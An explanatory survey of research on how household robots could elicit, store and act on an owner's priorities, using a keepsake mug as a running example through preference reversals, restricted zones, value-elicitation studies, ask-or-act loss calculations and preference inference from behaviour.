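People may not have a ready answer even to a well-defined question, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 with pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a very good chance of a small prize, such as a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the other offered a smaller chance of a larger prize, such as an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Each bet also carried a small possible loss, and with that included, these two bets were both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

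Psychologists call this a preference reversal. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prize, which is also in dollars, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people construct a preference while answering rather than simply looking up a stored one, and the form of the question affects the result.

A later experiment is closer to the robot's problem because it set safety against cost. In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes to participants. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When people chose between them, 67% took the safer one. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer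 programme. When people choose, they seem to favour whichever feature they consider more important, perhaps because that choice is the easiest to justify.

An app that asked Maria to choose between a careful plan and a quick one might therefore produce a more cautious robot than an app that asked her how many minutes the mug was worth. Repeating the same question would not reveal the problem, because she could give the same biased answer every time, but asking in two different ways might. Suppose she values the mug at 300 points when asked for a figure, but her choices imply 150. Both values are above 5, so the robot can take the detour without settling which is right. But unloading the whole shelf is worthwhile only if the mug is worth more than 200, so the robot should not rely on either number for that decision until Maria has considered that case specifically.

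Constructed preferences are not necessarily arbitrary. Maria would save her father's mug over a supermarket mug however the question was worded. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that people who elicit values should act as architects, who help someone build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one that already exists. A robot could do this by showing Maria the consequences of a setting before saving it: "With care at 9, I would take about 20 minutes longer and break something about once a year." But this would give the robot's maker some influence over what she decides she wants.

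### Zones, tags and spoken rules

Consumer robots let people set priorities mainly by marking places. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners have long kept them out of areas with magnetic strips, beacons that project an invisible wall, or boundaries drawn on the robot's map. In *Virtual Borders*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017) describe the drawbacks of these methods: strips are intrusive, beacons can create only straight boundaries, and points on a bare map are hard to match with points in the room.

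In one augmented reality system, a tablet shows the room through its camera and draws the border of the restricted area on top. Fifteen people with little knowledge of robotics used it to keep a robot off a carpet measuring 2 by 1.25 metres. It was as accurate as guiding the robot round the edge with a laser pointer or a visual marker, and much faster, since the robot didn't have to drive along the border. Users could also give an area any value from 0 (free) to 1 (blocked), so in principle they could tell the robot to avoid a zone when convenient or never to enter it.

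*Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways for users to mark off a zone around a breakable object. Thirty people, mostly students, used traffic cones, a map and augmented reality on a phone to protect a fragile object on a rickety table. Augmented reality was preferred by 60%, the map by 23% and the cones by 17%. To confirm that the robot had understood, 73% preferred to watch it drive around the zone.

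The researchers took larger zones as a sign of distrust, since a nervous user leaves a wider margin. Zones drawn on the map averaged 1.9 square metres, compared with about 1.2 for the other two methods. In a small flat, that difference could put much of a room off limits. With the cones, watching the robot drive round raised average trust from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but people who had watched it made larger zones (1.45 square metres against 0.93), which suggests less trust. The groups were small, so this may be chance. Still, designers should be wary of judging an interface only by how confident its users say they are.

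A zone protects a place, so if Maria carries the mug from the shelf to the kitchen, the zone no longer protects it. Zones for vacuum cleaners are also flat, but a robot with an arm needs zones with height, because it could otherwise reach over the shelf from outside the zone. For privacy, though, the user may want to protect a place. Besides its "no go" zones, NEO will be able to blur the faces of people it meets, according to The Robot Report.

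Marking individual objects solves the problem of the moving mug. Android Authority reported that the Saros Z70, a robot vacuum cleaner with an arm that lifts things weighing under 300 grams, lets owners define up to 50 obstacles of their own. If it recognises them by appearance, it may confuse two mugs of the same make. A small radio tag under the mug would distinguish them, although Maria may not want a sticker on her father's mug and the tag would have to survive washing. The tag would also only identify the mug, so Maria would still have to set a rule or a number for it.

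Roborock (2025) ships the Saros with its arm disabled, and the owner has to switch the arm on in the app. Until then, this general prohibition protects even the things that nobody has thought to mark.

Conditions are easier to express in speech than with any of these methods. "Don't touch the blue mug unless I've asked you to wash it, and move it if there's a leak" would take several screens of menus to enter. But the robot has to work out which mug is blue, whether a dripping tap is a leak and whether moving the whole tray counts as touching the mug. It could write the rule back to Maria in a fixed form, with separate lines for the object, the ban and the exceptions, so that she can correct it. This wouldn't ensure that the planner obeys the rule.

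### Student experiments at TU Delft

In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology compared ways of asking people about their values. They studied behaviour-support apps, which help people keep to goals such as drinking more water, so the results apply to household robots only by analogy. Each student built one interface and tested it with 15 people.

*Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values* (Krupskis, 2023) brings together five sets of results from students who used text, graphic or audio interfaces to ask people about their values. Some interfaces asked about one thing at a time, such as how enjoyable it is to drink water, while others asked for comparisons, such as between water and soda. They asked each question once in general and once about a particular situation, such as a party. The students converted the answers to weights from −10 to 10,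 showed people the resulting model of their values and let them correct it.

| Interface | Type of question | Average number of corrections | Average total size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical | Isolated | 1.33 | 8.00 |
| Text | Comparative | 0.80 | 9.67 |
| Audio | Isolated | 3.60 | 13.50 |
| Text | Isolated | 5.07 | 30.87 |
| Graphical | Comparative | 5.33 | 36.87 |

Isolated questions did better in the graphical interface and comparative questions did better in the textual one, so the experiments do not show which type of question is more accurate. *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning* (Mendez, 2023) found that the typical user who answered isolated questions in the graphical interface corrected nothing. *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface* (Kastelein, 2023) found that all 15 people who answered isolated questions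 in text changed something.

Differences in the students' procedures may explain the conflict. People who used the comparative text interface checked their models alone, and Krupskis observed that unsupervised people said they were satisfied sooner. People can also make few corrections because they are bored. The isolated version had 56 questions and the comparative one had 28, and Kastelein noticed fatigue with all five interfaces.

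Comparative questions with graphics did poorly because the software treated a preference for one thing as a dislike of the other. If someone strongly agreed that water was more enjoyable than soda, it gave water +10 and soda −10, so a person who liked both drinks was recorded as hating soda. A robot could make the same mistake if Maria told it that the laptop mattered more than the mug and it recorded the mug as something she wanted to get rid of. It should record only that she values the laptop more than the mug.

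The limits of the scale also frustrated people. One participant disliked running in general, and even more in the rain, but had already used the lowest value, −10. Another considered films bad for health in the long run but left the weight at 0 because a single film does no harm. In both cases, as in the slider problem, participants had to guess what range the numbers covered.

The students' supervisors, Pei-Yu Chen and Catholijn Jonker, had a broader aim. In *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023), they proposed that software should learn what users want through continuing conversation, partly because people can then express general ideas that are hard to extract from data. In a larger experiment, reported in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a health goal and a situation that might stop them from keeping to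 it. The chatbot then asked for their reasons in one of three ways: open questions, mostly "why"; open questions about specific topics such as other people and personal values; or the same specific questions with a list of answers.

People found the "why" series a worse experience than the specific open questions, and those who picked from lists thought the chatbot's summary of their reasons was less complete. The specific open questions avoided both problems. This suggests that a robot should ask "Does this mug remind you of someone?" and leave room for a full answer, rather than repeat "Why?" or offer a list of sentiments. However, most participants were under 35, and they were explaining lapses in diet or exercise, which may make people more defensive than being asked about a mug would.

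The tone matters too. The dissertation *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) summarises an earlier focus group in which people found it annoying or passive-aggressive when the software mentioned their values explicitly, and reported feeling judged or guilty. Maria might be happy to explain where the mug came from but dislike a robot that announces how much she values family.

### A robot that asks why

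In *Effectiveness of Conversational Robots Capable of Estimating and Modeling User Values*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) of the University of Osaka adapted laddering, an interview technique from consumer research in which the interviewer keeps asking why something matters until the answers reach a general value. A humanlike robot asked people about their hobbies and why they liked them. A language model then divided each reason among ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition and achievement. The system also guessed at other likes and dislikes, bringing the total to 30, and looked for values that recurred among them. Afterwards, the robot told the person what it thought they valued and asked whether it was right.

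Thirty-five people, with an average age of 21, talked to three versions of the robot. They agreed with 78% of its statements about their values when it used the estimates, and with 61% when it picked values at random. The system had therefore learned something, but agreement is weak evidence because participants also agreed with most of the random statements. In one published conversation, a participant agreed that they valued excitement and challenge, then "more or less" agreed that they valued conservation. Schwartz's theory treats conservation as opposed to openness to change, which includes excitement and challenge.

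Participants also reported more new insights into their values after talking to the version that used the estimates. They may have discovered something true about themselves, or, if people construct preferences while answering, the robot may have supplied part of the answer. In that case, their answers to a later question would show that they agreed with what the robot had supplied.

Labels such as "tradition" are also too general to guide how a robot handles the objects on Maria's shelf. If she says that she keeps the mug because her father drank from it every morning, the system might record "benevolence" or "tradition". Her actual words are more useful because they suggest that the robot should also be careful with her father's other things. A household robot that asks users why they keep an object should store the reason alongside any value it infers.

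### Settings for a keepsake, a hazard and a convenience

For a keepsake, a ban on particular actions usually works better than a slider. Maria can forbid the robot to throw away, give away or repair anything that belonged to her father, without assigning any of it a value. The ban should apply wherever the object is, which requires a tag or a reliable way of recognising it, and should allow for emergencies. A keepsake also needs a point value or a risk limit when the robot works nearby, since a ban on touching doesn't prevent accidents such as a bump from the robot's elbow or a falling vase. Maria is willing to value the mug at 300 points, so the planner can use that value. For the urn, she could instead set a maximum risk, such as one accident in 100,000 visits. If she banned all contact with fifty keepsakes, the robot could hardly clean the room.

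A hazard such as a hot stove or a bottle of pills calls for a strict priority order with a threshold, like the floor against serious injury, which the planner applies before anything else. Many hazards are present only some of the time, so the setting also needs to state when it applies. Maria might say "keep the pan handles turned in while the stove is on", which is more precise than a permanent no-go zone around the stove and lets the robot clean the stove when it is cold.

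Weights suit matters of convenience, such as whether to vacuum before breakfast or how neatly to fold towels. Maria will happily trade these against one another, and she can easily correct a mistake the next day. A ranking may be enough if she only wants the robot to do the kitchen before the hall. If the app uses sliders, it should show what each end means in minutes or creased towels.

The settings will sometimes conflict. Suppose the pills have rolled behind the urn, a toddler is visiting, and the robot cannot reach the pills without moving the urn. The limit on injury should take priority over the ban on touching, so the robot should move the urn if nobody else can get to the pills in time. If there is only dust behind the urn, the robot should follow the ban, leave the dust there and mention it to Maria.

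## When a robot should ask before it acts

Most of Maria's belongings will have no tag, rule or number, however carefully she sets up her robot. When the robot comes to one of these, it can act on its best guess, leave the object alone or ask her. Asking takes up her time and attention, so the planner can treat it as another action with a penalty and compare it with the other two.

### Three options for a chipped mug

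Suppose Maria asks the robot to clear the rubbish out of a cupboard, and it finds a chipped mug that she has never mentioned. Let q be the probability that the mug is a keepsake, which the robot might guess from how she treats similar things. Throwing away a keepsake costs 300 points, and interrupting Maria costs 0.5. If the robot leaves a mug that she wanted gone, she has to deal with it herself, which costs 1 point. Assuming that she always answers correctly, the expected losses are:

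throw away: 300 × q

ask: 0.5

leave: 1 × (1 − q)

If 300q is less than 0.5, which means q is below 1/600 (about 0.17%), throwing the mug away is better than asking. If 0.5 is less than 1 − q, which means q is below 1/2, asking is better than leaving the mug. When q is above 1/2, Maria would probably tell the robot to leave the mug, so asking isn't worth the interruption.

| Chance of a keepsake (q) | Throw away | Ask | Leave | Robot's choice |
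|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Throw away |
| 2% | 6 | 0.5 | 0.98 | Ask |
| 40% | 120 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Ask |
| 70% | 210 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Leave |

The robot should therefore ask if one chipped mug in fifty is a keepsake (q = 2%), as estimated earlier. If a keepsake were worth 3,000 points instead of 300, the lower threshold would fall to 1/6,000, but the upper one would stay at 1/2. The robot would then ask in some cases where it would otherwise have thrown the object away, but it would still leave the same objects alone.

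The penalty for leaving the mug is never more than 1 point, so asking can never save more than about half a point here. If guests are at the door and the penalty for interrupting is 2 points, the robot shouldn't ask. It should throw the mug away if q is below 1/301 and otherwise leave it.

One important assumption is that the robot faces the decision only once. If it clears the cupboard every week, one answer can cover many visits. Over ten visits, the robot loses 10 points by leaving an unwanted mug, so asking is worthwhile until q reaches 95%.

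The other is that Maria always answers correctly. Suppose she is half listening and tells the robot to throw away one in every hundred keepsakes it asks about. The cost of asking is then 0.5 + 0.01 × 300 × q, or 0.5 + 3q, which is less than the cost of leaving the mug only if q is below 1/8. The robot could reduce this risk by holding up the mug when it asks, or by keeping discarded things in a box until the bins go out.

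### A loss matrix for instructions

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same reasoning to any instruction given to a robot that plans with a language model. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe (it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no right to give it). The robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. The operator, whoever is responsible for the robot, fills in a loss matrix, a table of how bad each action would be in each condition. Derner used these numbers:

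| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each condition and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose Maria says "put the old mug in the bin", and the robot estimates an 80% chance that only one mug fits the description and a 20% chance that two do. The expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for executing the instruction and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for asking, so the robot asks. It would execute the instruction if the probability that the meaning was clear were above 5/6.

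For all four conditions together, the matrix gives two rules. The robot executes if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

and refuses if

4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3

In all other cases it asks. The 18 is the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction (20) minus the penalty for asking about it (2). Raising the 20 makes the robot ask more and execute less but not refuse more, just as a more precious mug moves only the lower threshold. With two conditions instead of four, the method reduces to a formula for three-way decisions that Yao published in 2010. For the mug, that formula also gives 1/600 and 1/2.

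Earlier robots mostly asked when they were uncertain, regardless of the stakes. The KnowNo system, for example, asks for help whenever more than one action remains plausible. If Maria wants a coffee and two identical supermarket mugs are clean, a robot that follows this rule strictly would ask which one to use, even though she wouldn't care.

Derner tested the method on 441 household instructions it had not seen, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The average loss per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the same models simply chose between the three actions, 0.82 when they wrote a plan without any check, and 0.57 when their prompt included the loss matrix. *CATWAY* also executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household test and two further tests, even after a scripted person insisted on them.

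*CATWAY* had a lower loss, but it asked about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% for the models that simply chose an action, and executed only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92%. It also queried the language model 11 times per decision instead of once, and it had learned from 432 labelled household instructions that those models did not see. Simpler methods that learned from the same examples had losses of 0.37 to 0.40, so the examples probably account for much of the improvement.

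The experiment used only text, and the people's replies were scripted. Derner chose the numbers in the matrix instead of asking operators for theirs. A user study Derner cites found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses, so some owners might want a higher penalty for refusing. Maria would also need more than one matrix. The worst error in Derner's matrix is five times as bad as refusing a clear instruction, but for her, throwing out her father's mug is 300 times as bad as leaving an unwanted one in the cupboard.

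### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

A robot's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things turn out to be true. Of the mugs it gives a 2% chance of being keepsakes, about 2% should be keepsakes. If the true figure is 2% but the robot estimates 0.1%, it will throw every such mug away and lose an expected 6 points each time, when asking would have lost only 0.5. If the true figure is 0.1% but the robot estimates 2%, it will ask about mugs it could have thrown away, which loses only an extra 0.2 points each time.

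Language models don't reliably supply such probabilities. Derner also tried the simpler method of asking a model the same question ten times and counting its answers. Depending on the model, all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions. A model can still be wrong when all ten agree, so the method added a small number, fitted to the labelled examples, to the count for each condition.

For one model, Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, the fitted number was 0.447. Ten votes for "clear" then gave a probability of 88.6% for clear and 3.8% for each of the other three conditions. The robot needed more than about 95% to execute an instruction, so it asked every time. In tests set in a factory and an office building, the model voted unanimously for "clear" 42 times and was right each time, so the resulting questions were all needless. With a fitted number of 0.398, the probability would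 have been 89.7% and the threshold about 86%, so the robot would have executed all 42 instructions.

*CATWAY* avoids this by also having the model rate, from 0 to 1, how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. A statistical formula then turns the votes and ratings into probabilities. For Gemma, this cut the average loss in those two settings from 0.271 to 0.028.

Calibration is harder for keepsakes because the acceptable risk of throwing one away by mistake is so low. If mistakes occur at a rate of 1 in 600, the robot would have to follow up on hundreds of discarded mugs to expect one mistake, and no household owns that many. A manufacturer could pool data from many homes, but only about mugs in general. A robot can therefore hardly ever justify throwing away an unfamiliar mug without asking.

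### Choosing the question

A question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what the robot does. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, built a planning method on this idea. Their robot divides everything it could change in a home into what it may change, what it must not change and what it is unsure about. It treats anything it is unsure about as off limits until the user gives permission.

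In one example, a simulated robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve opening a door, in some cases after moving a box. The robot works out which plan would be best under different combinations of permissions, and asks only about things that one of these plans would change. None of these plans involves the third box or the outside door, so the robot never asks about them. It also makes sense to ask about the inner door before the boxes, because moving a box is pointless if the door has to stay shut.

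If the robot may interrupt the user only once, it has to choose among the remaining questions. Zhang and colleagues make this choice by minimax regret. Regret is how much the robot loses by asking one question when another would have been better. The robot finds the largest possible regret for each question and asks the question whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose Maria's robot has a slow but safe way to clean behind a cabinet. Permission to move a sealed box of her father's papers would save 15 points, and permission to move the vase would save 12. If the robot asks about the box, the largest regret is 12, which occurs if she refuses but would have let it move the vase. If it asks about the vase, the largest regret is 15, so the method has the robot ask about the box.

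This doesn't require an estimate of what Maria will say, which is useful in a new home, but it can waste the question. If there is a 5% chance that she would let the robot move the papers and a 90% chance for the vase, the expected savings are 0.75 points for the papers and 10.8 for the vase. A robot with even rough estimates should ask about the vase, which also avoids a question that might upset her.

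*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used minimax regret to decide when to stop asking questions, stopping once the largest possible regret had fallen to an acceptable level. A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers the case where a robot knows no safe plan. The robot tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

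In the 2018 method, the robot learns only about the object it asks about. Maria's answers would also help it judge other objects. Once she has said that the mug was her father's, the robot may not need to ask about the jumper it found in the same box.

The robot can also choose how to ask. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a simulated robot pick both the situations to ask about and the form of the answer, such as a yes or no, a correction or a demonstration. The robot concentrated on situations where its predictions had been wrong. It chose a form based on how much it had learned from each one, how much effort each required and how likely each was to get an answer. In one test, the robot had to learn that breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet.

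Across four simulated tasks, this method avoided damage as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections worked well on their own but required someone to watch the robot constantly. Anand and Saisubramanian assumed feedback would be immediate and accurate, and they have not yet tested the method with real users.

### A budget for annoyance

People find the fifth question in ten minutes more annoying than the first. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues gave a simulated office robot an annoyance budget for each person, which its questions could not exceed. Each question counts in full when asked, and its effect shrinks by 5% with each later question. If each question adds 1 to the total, three in a row bring it to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.85.

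The method then adjusts the total for how willing the person is to answer questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. With w for willingness and T for the running total, the formula is

annoyance = (10 − w) + (1 − αᵀ) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05w

The three questions come to about 4.5 for someone with a willingness of 8. The total rises to about 11.3 for someone with a willingness of 2, mostly because the first interruption alone adds 8. With a budget of 14, the robot could ask the willing person many more questions but would soon have to stop asking the reluctant one.

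The robot looks for the set of questions that would remove the most uncertainty within its budget. It estimates uncertainty by filling in the missing preferences in three different ways and checking how much the results disagree. The best version updated its choice of questions after every answer. It typically asked each person 3 to 6 questions, while a version that chose all its questions at once and one that chose them at random typically asked 7 to 11. The best version's estimates were also more accurate, especially with larger budgets.

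The office workers in this test were simulated, and the questions were about things like when to empty the bins. In a home, a method that looks only at uncertainty could use up Maria's patience on the bins before it needs to ask about the mug. A safer method would raise the penalty for interrupting with each recent question and compare it with the stakes. If the penalty rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the robot would still ask about a mug with a 2% chance of being a keepsake, but not about one with a 20% chance. If it rose to 1, the robot would stop asking and leave both mugs in the cupboard, which is the safe result.

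### Deciding not to place an object

Tidying robots need the option of leaving things alone, even when nobody wants to throw anything away. Most earlier tidying software assumed that every object had a proper place for the robot to find. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) added "unplaced" to the list of possible destinations. Its system, APOLLO, trains a small model on a few examples of how one user has arranged one room. If the model's two best guesses for an object are nearly tied, APOLLO consults a large language model.

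Collin and Ayub tested it on rooms arranged by 30 synthetic users played by a language model. Each score is the average share of correct decisions.

| System | Objects that belonged somewhere | Objects the user wanted left unplaced | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Small personal model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The small personal model was much better than the language model at leaving things alone, and consulting the language model made the personal model worse at this. The language model was Llama 3.3, and a newer one might do better, but no language model can predict a private habit unless the examples reveal it. Even APOLLO found a place for more than half of the things that the synthetic users wanted left out.

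When APOLLO is unsure, it could ask the user instead of asking a language model. But it was unsure about 57% of the objects in this test, which would mean about 11 questions in a room with 20 things to tidy. An "unplaced" object can also reflect a confident prediction. One of the synthetic users left out most objects on principle, and APOLLO could be quite confident in predicting this. A household robot needs to record separately when it left something alone because it was unsure what the user wanted.

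### Questions through smart glasses

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot's questions with real people. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot, so it can ask about an object while they are handling it.

The software first identifies the object and lists household jobs the robot might need it for. A language model then suggests personal facts that could affect those jobs, such as who owns a cup. For each fact, the model must generate two possible answers and explain how each would change the robot's behaviour. The software drops any question the user has already answered and postpones any the user recently skipped.

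It then gives each remaining question a score from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing, and another from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot:

value = relevance × usefulness

The robot asks the question with the highest value, or none if every value is zero. If Maria is drinking from a mug, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" might score 2 × 2 = 4. Asking whether guests may use it might score 1 × 2 = 2. Asking whether the robot may throw it away if it breaks might score 0 × 2 = 0, so the robot would leave that question for later.

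This scoring is sensible for everyday habits but less so for keepsakes. The maximum usefulness score is 2, so a question that could save her father's mug can rank no higher than one about her taste in drinks. The robot also asks only about things it can see, so it may not ask about the brooch in the attic until somebody is clearing the attic out.

In the experiment, 18 people aged 19 to 33 unpacked and tidied boxes of five everyday objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. Each person did three rounds, in varying order. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another the robot asked its questions after they had finished, and in the third it asked them during the task. It could ask at most three questions per object. Afterwards, participants rated each round from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more effort or trouble.

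| Measure | User led | Robot asked afterwards | Robot asked during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The clearest benefit was that people no longer had to work out what information the robot needed, whether it asked during the task or afterwards. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the rounds. Questions during the task seemed to interrupt people more, but the evidence is weak because the difference across all three rounds was not significant. The result on recall comes from a single questionnaire item.

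In interviews, one participant said the questions prompted them to mention uses and storage places they would never have brought up themselves. Another thought only a few objects were worth asking about and preferred to lead. Some liked to answer with the object in their hand, while others wanted to finish the job and sit down first. The system was sometimes slow, so questions about one object arrived after people had moved on to the next. One participant wondered "What did you remember?" when the robot said it had remembered an answer.

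Hu and colleagues supplied all the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own, so the study provides no direct evidence about real attachments. Someone willing to explain what a laboratory cup is for might not want to explain why she keeps a chipped one at home, especially while she is washing up. Each participant attended only one session of about an hour, and the researchers did not measure whether the robot had learned the right facts.

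### Frequent or rare questions

One reason for a robot to ask often is that a question bothers the user much less than losing a keepsake would, and the robot can use a single answer for years. People also leave out things that seem obvious to them, as several of Hu and colleagues' participants did, so a robot that waits for its user to volunteer information may never get it.

Leaving an object alone protects it just as well as asking does, and usually does little harm. Asking three questions about each of 500 belongings would mean 1,500 questions, and someone who has answered hundreds of them may start saying yes without thinking, which can make the answers too unreliable to act on. If Maria wrongly gave up 5% of the keepsakes that the robot asked about, asking would be better than leaving a mug alone only if q were below 1/32.

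It seems better for the robot to ask before doing anything irreversible and save its other questions for later. It could put doubtful objects aside and go through them with Maria once a week. If the penalty for a conversation about ten objects is 2 points, the penalty per question is 0.2, and asking about a mug is worthwhile until q reaches 80%. Participants found it harder to recall details when the robot asked afterwards, but they had moved away from the table by then. Having the objects in front of her should help Maria, and the robot could show her a photograph of anything she would not want moved.

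A robot also needs to notice when it is asking too much. Derner suggests watching how often people confirm their original instruction. Suppose Maria has told the robot to throw away 200 chipped mugs in a row, perhaps while clearing out a café. By a standard estimate, the chance that the next one is a keepsake is 1/(200 + 2), or about 0.5%. That is still above 1/600, so by her own figures the robot should keep asking until she has given the same answer about 600 times. She would lose patience long before then, which suggests that 0.5 points undervalues her attention. One broader question, such as "Shall I throw away every chipped mug with the café's logo on it?", would spare her most of the interruptions.

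## Inferring priorities from choices, habits and the state of the home

A robot that shares a home with Maria can learn a lot about what she values without asking. She handles some things carefully and others carelessly, grabs the robot's arm when it worries her, and decided long ago where most of her belongings go. Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from their choices, corrections or behaviour. If it worked well enough, the robot could ask only about the few objects it couldn't work out. The value of her father's mug would be hard to infer from her behaviour, because she drinks from it only once a year.

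### Choices and physical corrections

A choice between two plans limits what an object can be worth to the user. If Maria prefers a detour with a 0.5-point penalty to a short route with a 10% chance of breaking the mug, the mug must be worth more than 5 points to her. If she would also rather have the robot unload the whole shelf, a 20-point penalty, than take that risk, the mug must be worth more than 200. If she accepts the risk to avoid an even slower plan with a 35-point penalty, it must be worth less than 350. These three choices put the value between 200 and 350 without Maria having to name a figure. The Bradley-Terry model, described earlier, allows for people who choose inconsistently.

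Showing Maria pairs of plans is still a form of asking, although an easy one to answer. A physical correction needs no question at all. If the robot's arm passes too close to the mug, she pushes it away, and the robot compares the path it had planned with the path she pushed it onto. A simple learning rule changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed the feature:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature after the push − feature before it)

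Suppose the push moves the arm from 5 to 25 centimetres from the mug. The vase is on the other side, so the push also brings the arm from 30 to 18 centimetres from it. With a learning rate of 0.1 per centimetre, the weight on distance from the mug rises by 2 and the weight on distance from the vase falls by 1.2. The robot has learned that Maria cares less about the vase, which isn't what she meant. One remedy is to let each push change only the weight of the feature that changed most.

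The push protects the mug only if the robot has a feature for that particular mug. If the feature is "distance from crockery", the robot will become more careful around every cup in the house. Maria also has to be in the room when the robot is already doing something risky, so she can't push its arm away from a cupboard it is clearing out while she is at work.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) interprets vague requests by using a person's choices about which jobs to hand over to the robot. A vision-language model rates each household job on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down or gripping. A statistical model then compares the jobs the user did alone over the past seven days with those they gave to the robot.

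In the tests, the user's last request was only "help me with the laundry". If the earlier requests had involved reaching high places, the system most often offered to fetch a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. If they had involved bending, it offered to pick up a sock from the floor. When the model had more time to reason, at least one of its top two suggestions fitted both the earlier requests and the laundry task in 29 of 30 trials. The researchers staged the activities and judged the suggestions themselves, so the trials don't show whether real users would have wanted this help.

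The same comparison might identify a keepsake. If Maria gives the robot all the washing-up except one mug, which she always washes herself, that mug is probably special. *PARAssist* would not detect this, because it compares the demands of the jobs, and one mug is no harder to wash than another. A version that compared objects could detect the exception, but if Maria washed the mug only once a year, it would need a memory much longer than seven days.

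### How a home is arranged

Researchers have tried for years to learn people's preferences from where they keep their things. *My House, My Rules* (2022), by Ivan Kapelyukh and Edward Johns, extracted a numerical "tidying style" from rooms that a user had arranged. TidyBot (2023) had a language model summarise a few examples of a user's placements as general rules. For Maria, one rule might be "mugs go in the kitchen cupboard". That would be right for every mug except her father's, which she keeps on the shelf, and a robot following the rule would put it away with the others.

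A numerical style doesn't tell anyone why an object belongs where it does. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, therefore proposed four reasons, which they call constructs:

- Spatial practicality: the object fits naturally in that part of the room.
- Habitual convenience: people can easily reach the things they use often.
- Semantic coherence: things that people use together stay together.
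- Commonsense appropriateness: most people would expect to find the object there.

In one study, 63 people dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The ratings fell into four groups that broadly matched the study's constructs of spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. People who gave higher ratings for any of the first three were more satisfied with their arrangements, but the link with commonsense appropriateness was too weak to be sure of. Any two people's layouts had little in common, scoring 0.27 on average on a scale from 0 (no shared placements) to 1 (identical). A planner that used the individual weights of four participants put between 40% and 90% of the objects where those people had put them.

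The formula for habitual convenience shows what would happen to the father's mug. For a single object, it amounts to

score = 1 − (frequency of use − ease of reach)²

Frequency of use and ease of reach both run from 0 to 1, and frequency is relative to the object that Maria uses most. If she uses another mug every day and her father's once a year, the frequency for his is 1/365, or about 0.003. His mug scores about 0.36 on an open shelf with an ease of reach of 0.8, and 0.99 at the back of a high cupboard with an ease of reach of 0.1. The score therefore favours moving the mug out of sight. Semantic coherence and common sense would both favour the kitchen. The mug is on the shelf because Maria is attached to it, and none of the constructs covers attachment.

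This experiment was very unlikely to detect attachment, because the participants were arranging pictures of candles, puzzle boxes and other things they had never owned. When asked what else had influenced them, some participants mentioned aesthetics or other people, and Fashae and colleagues suggest that these themes might lead to further constructs.

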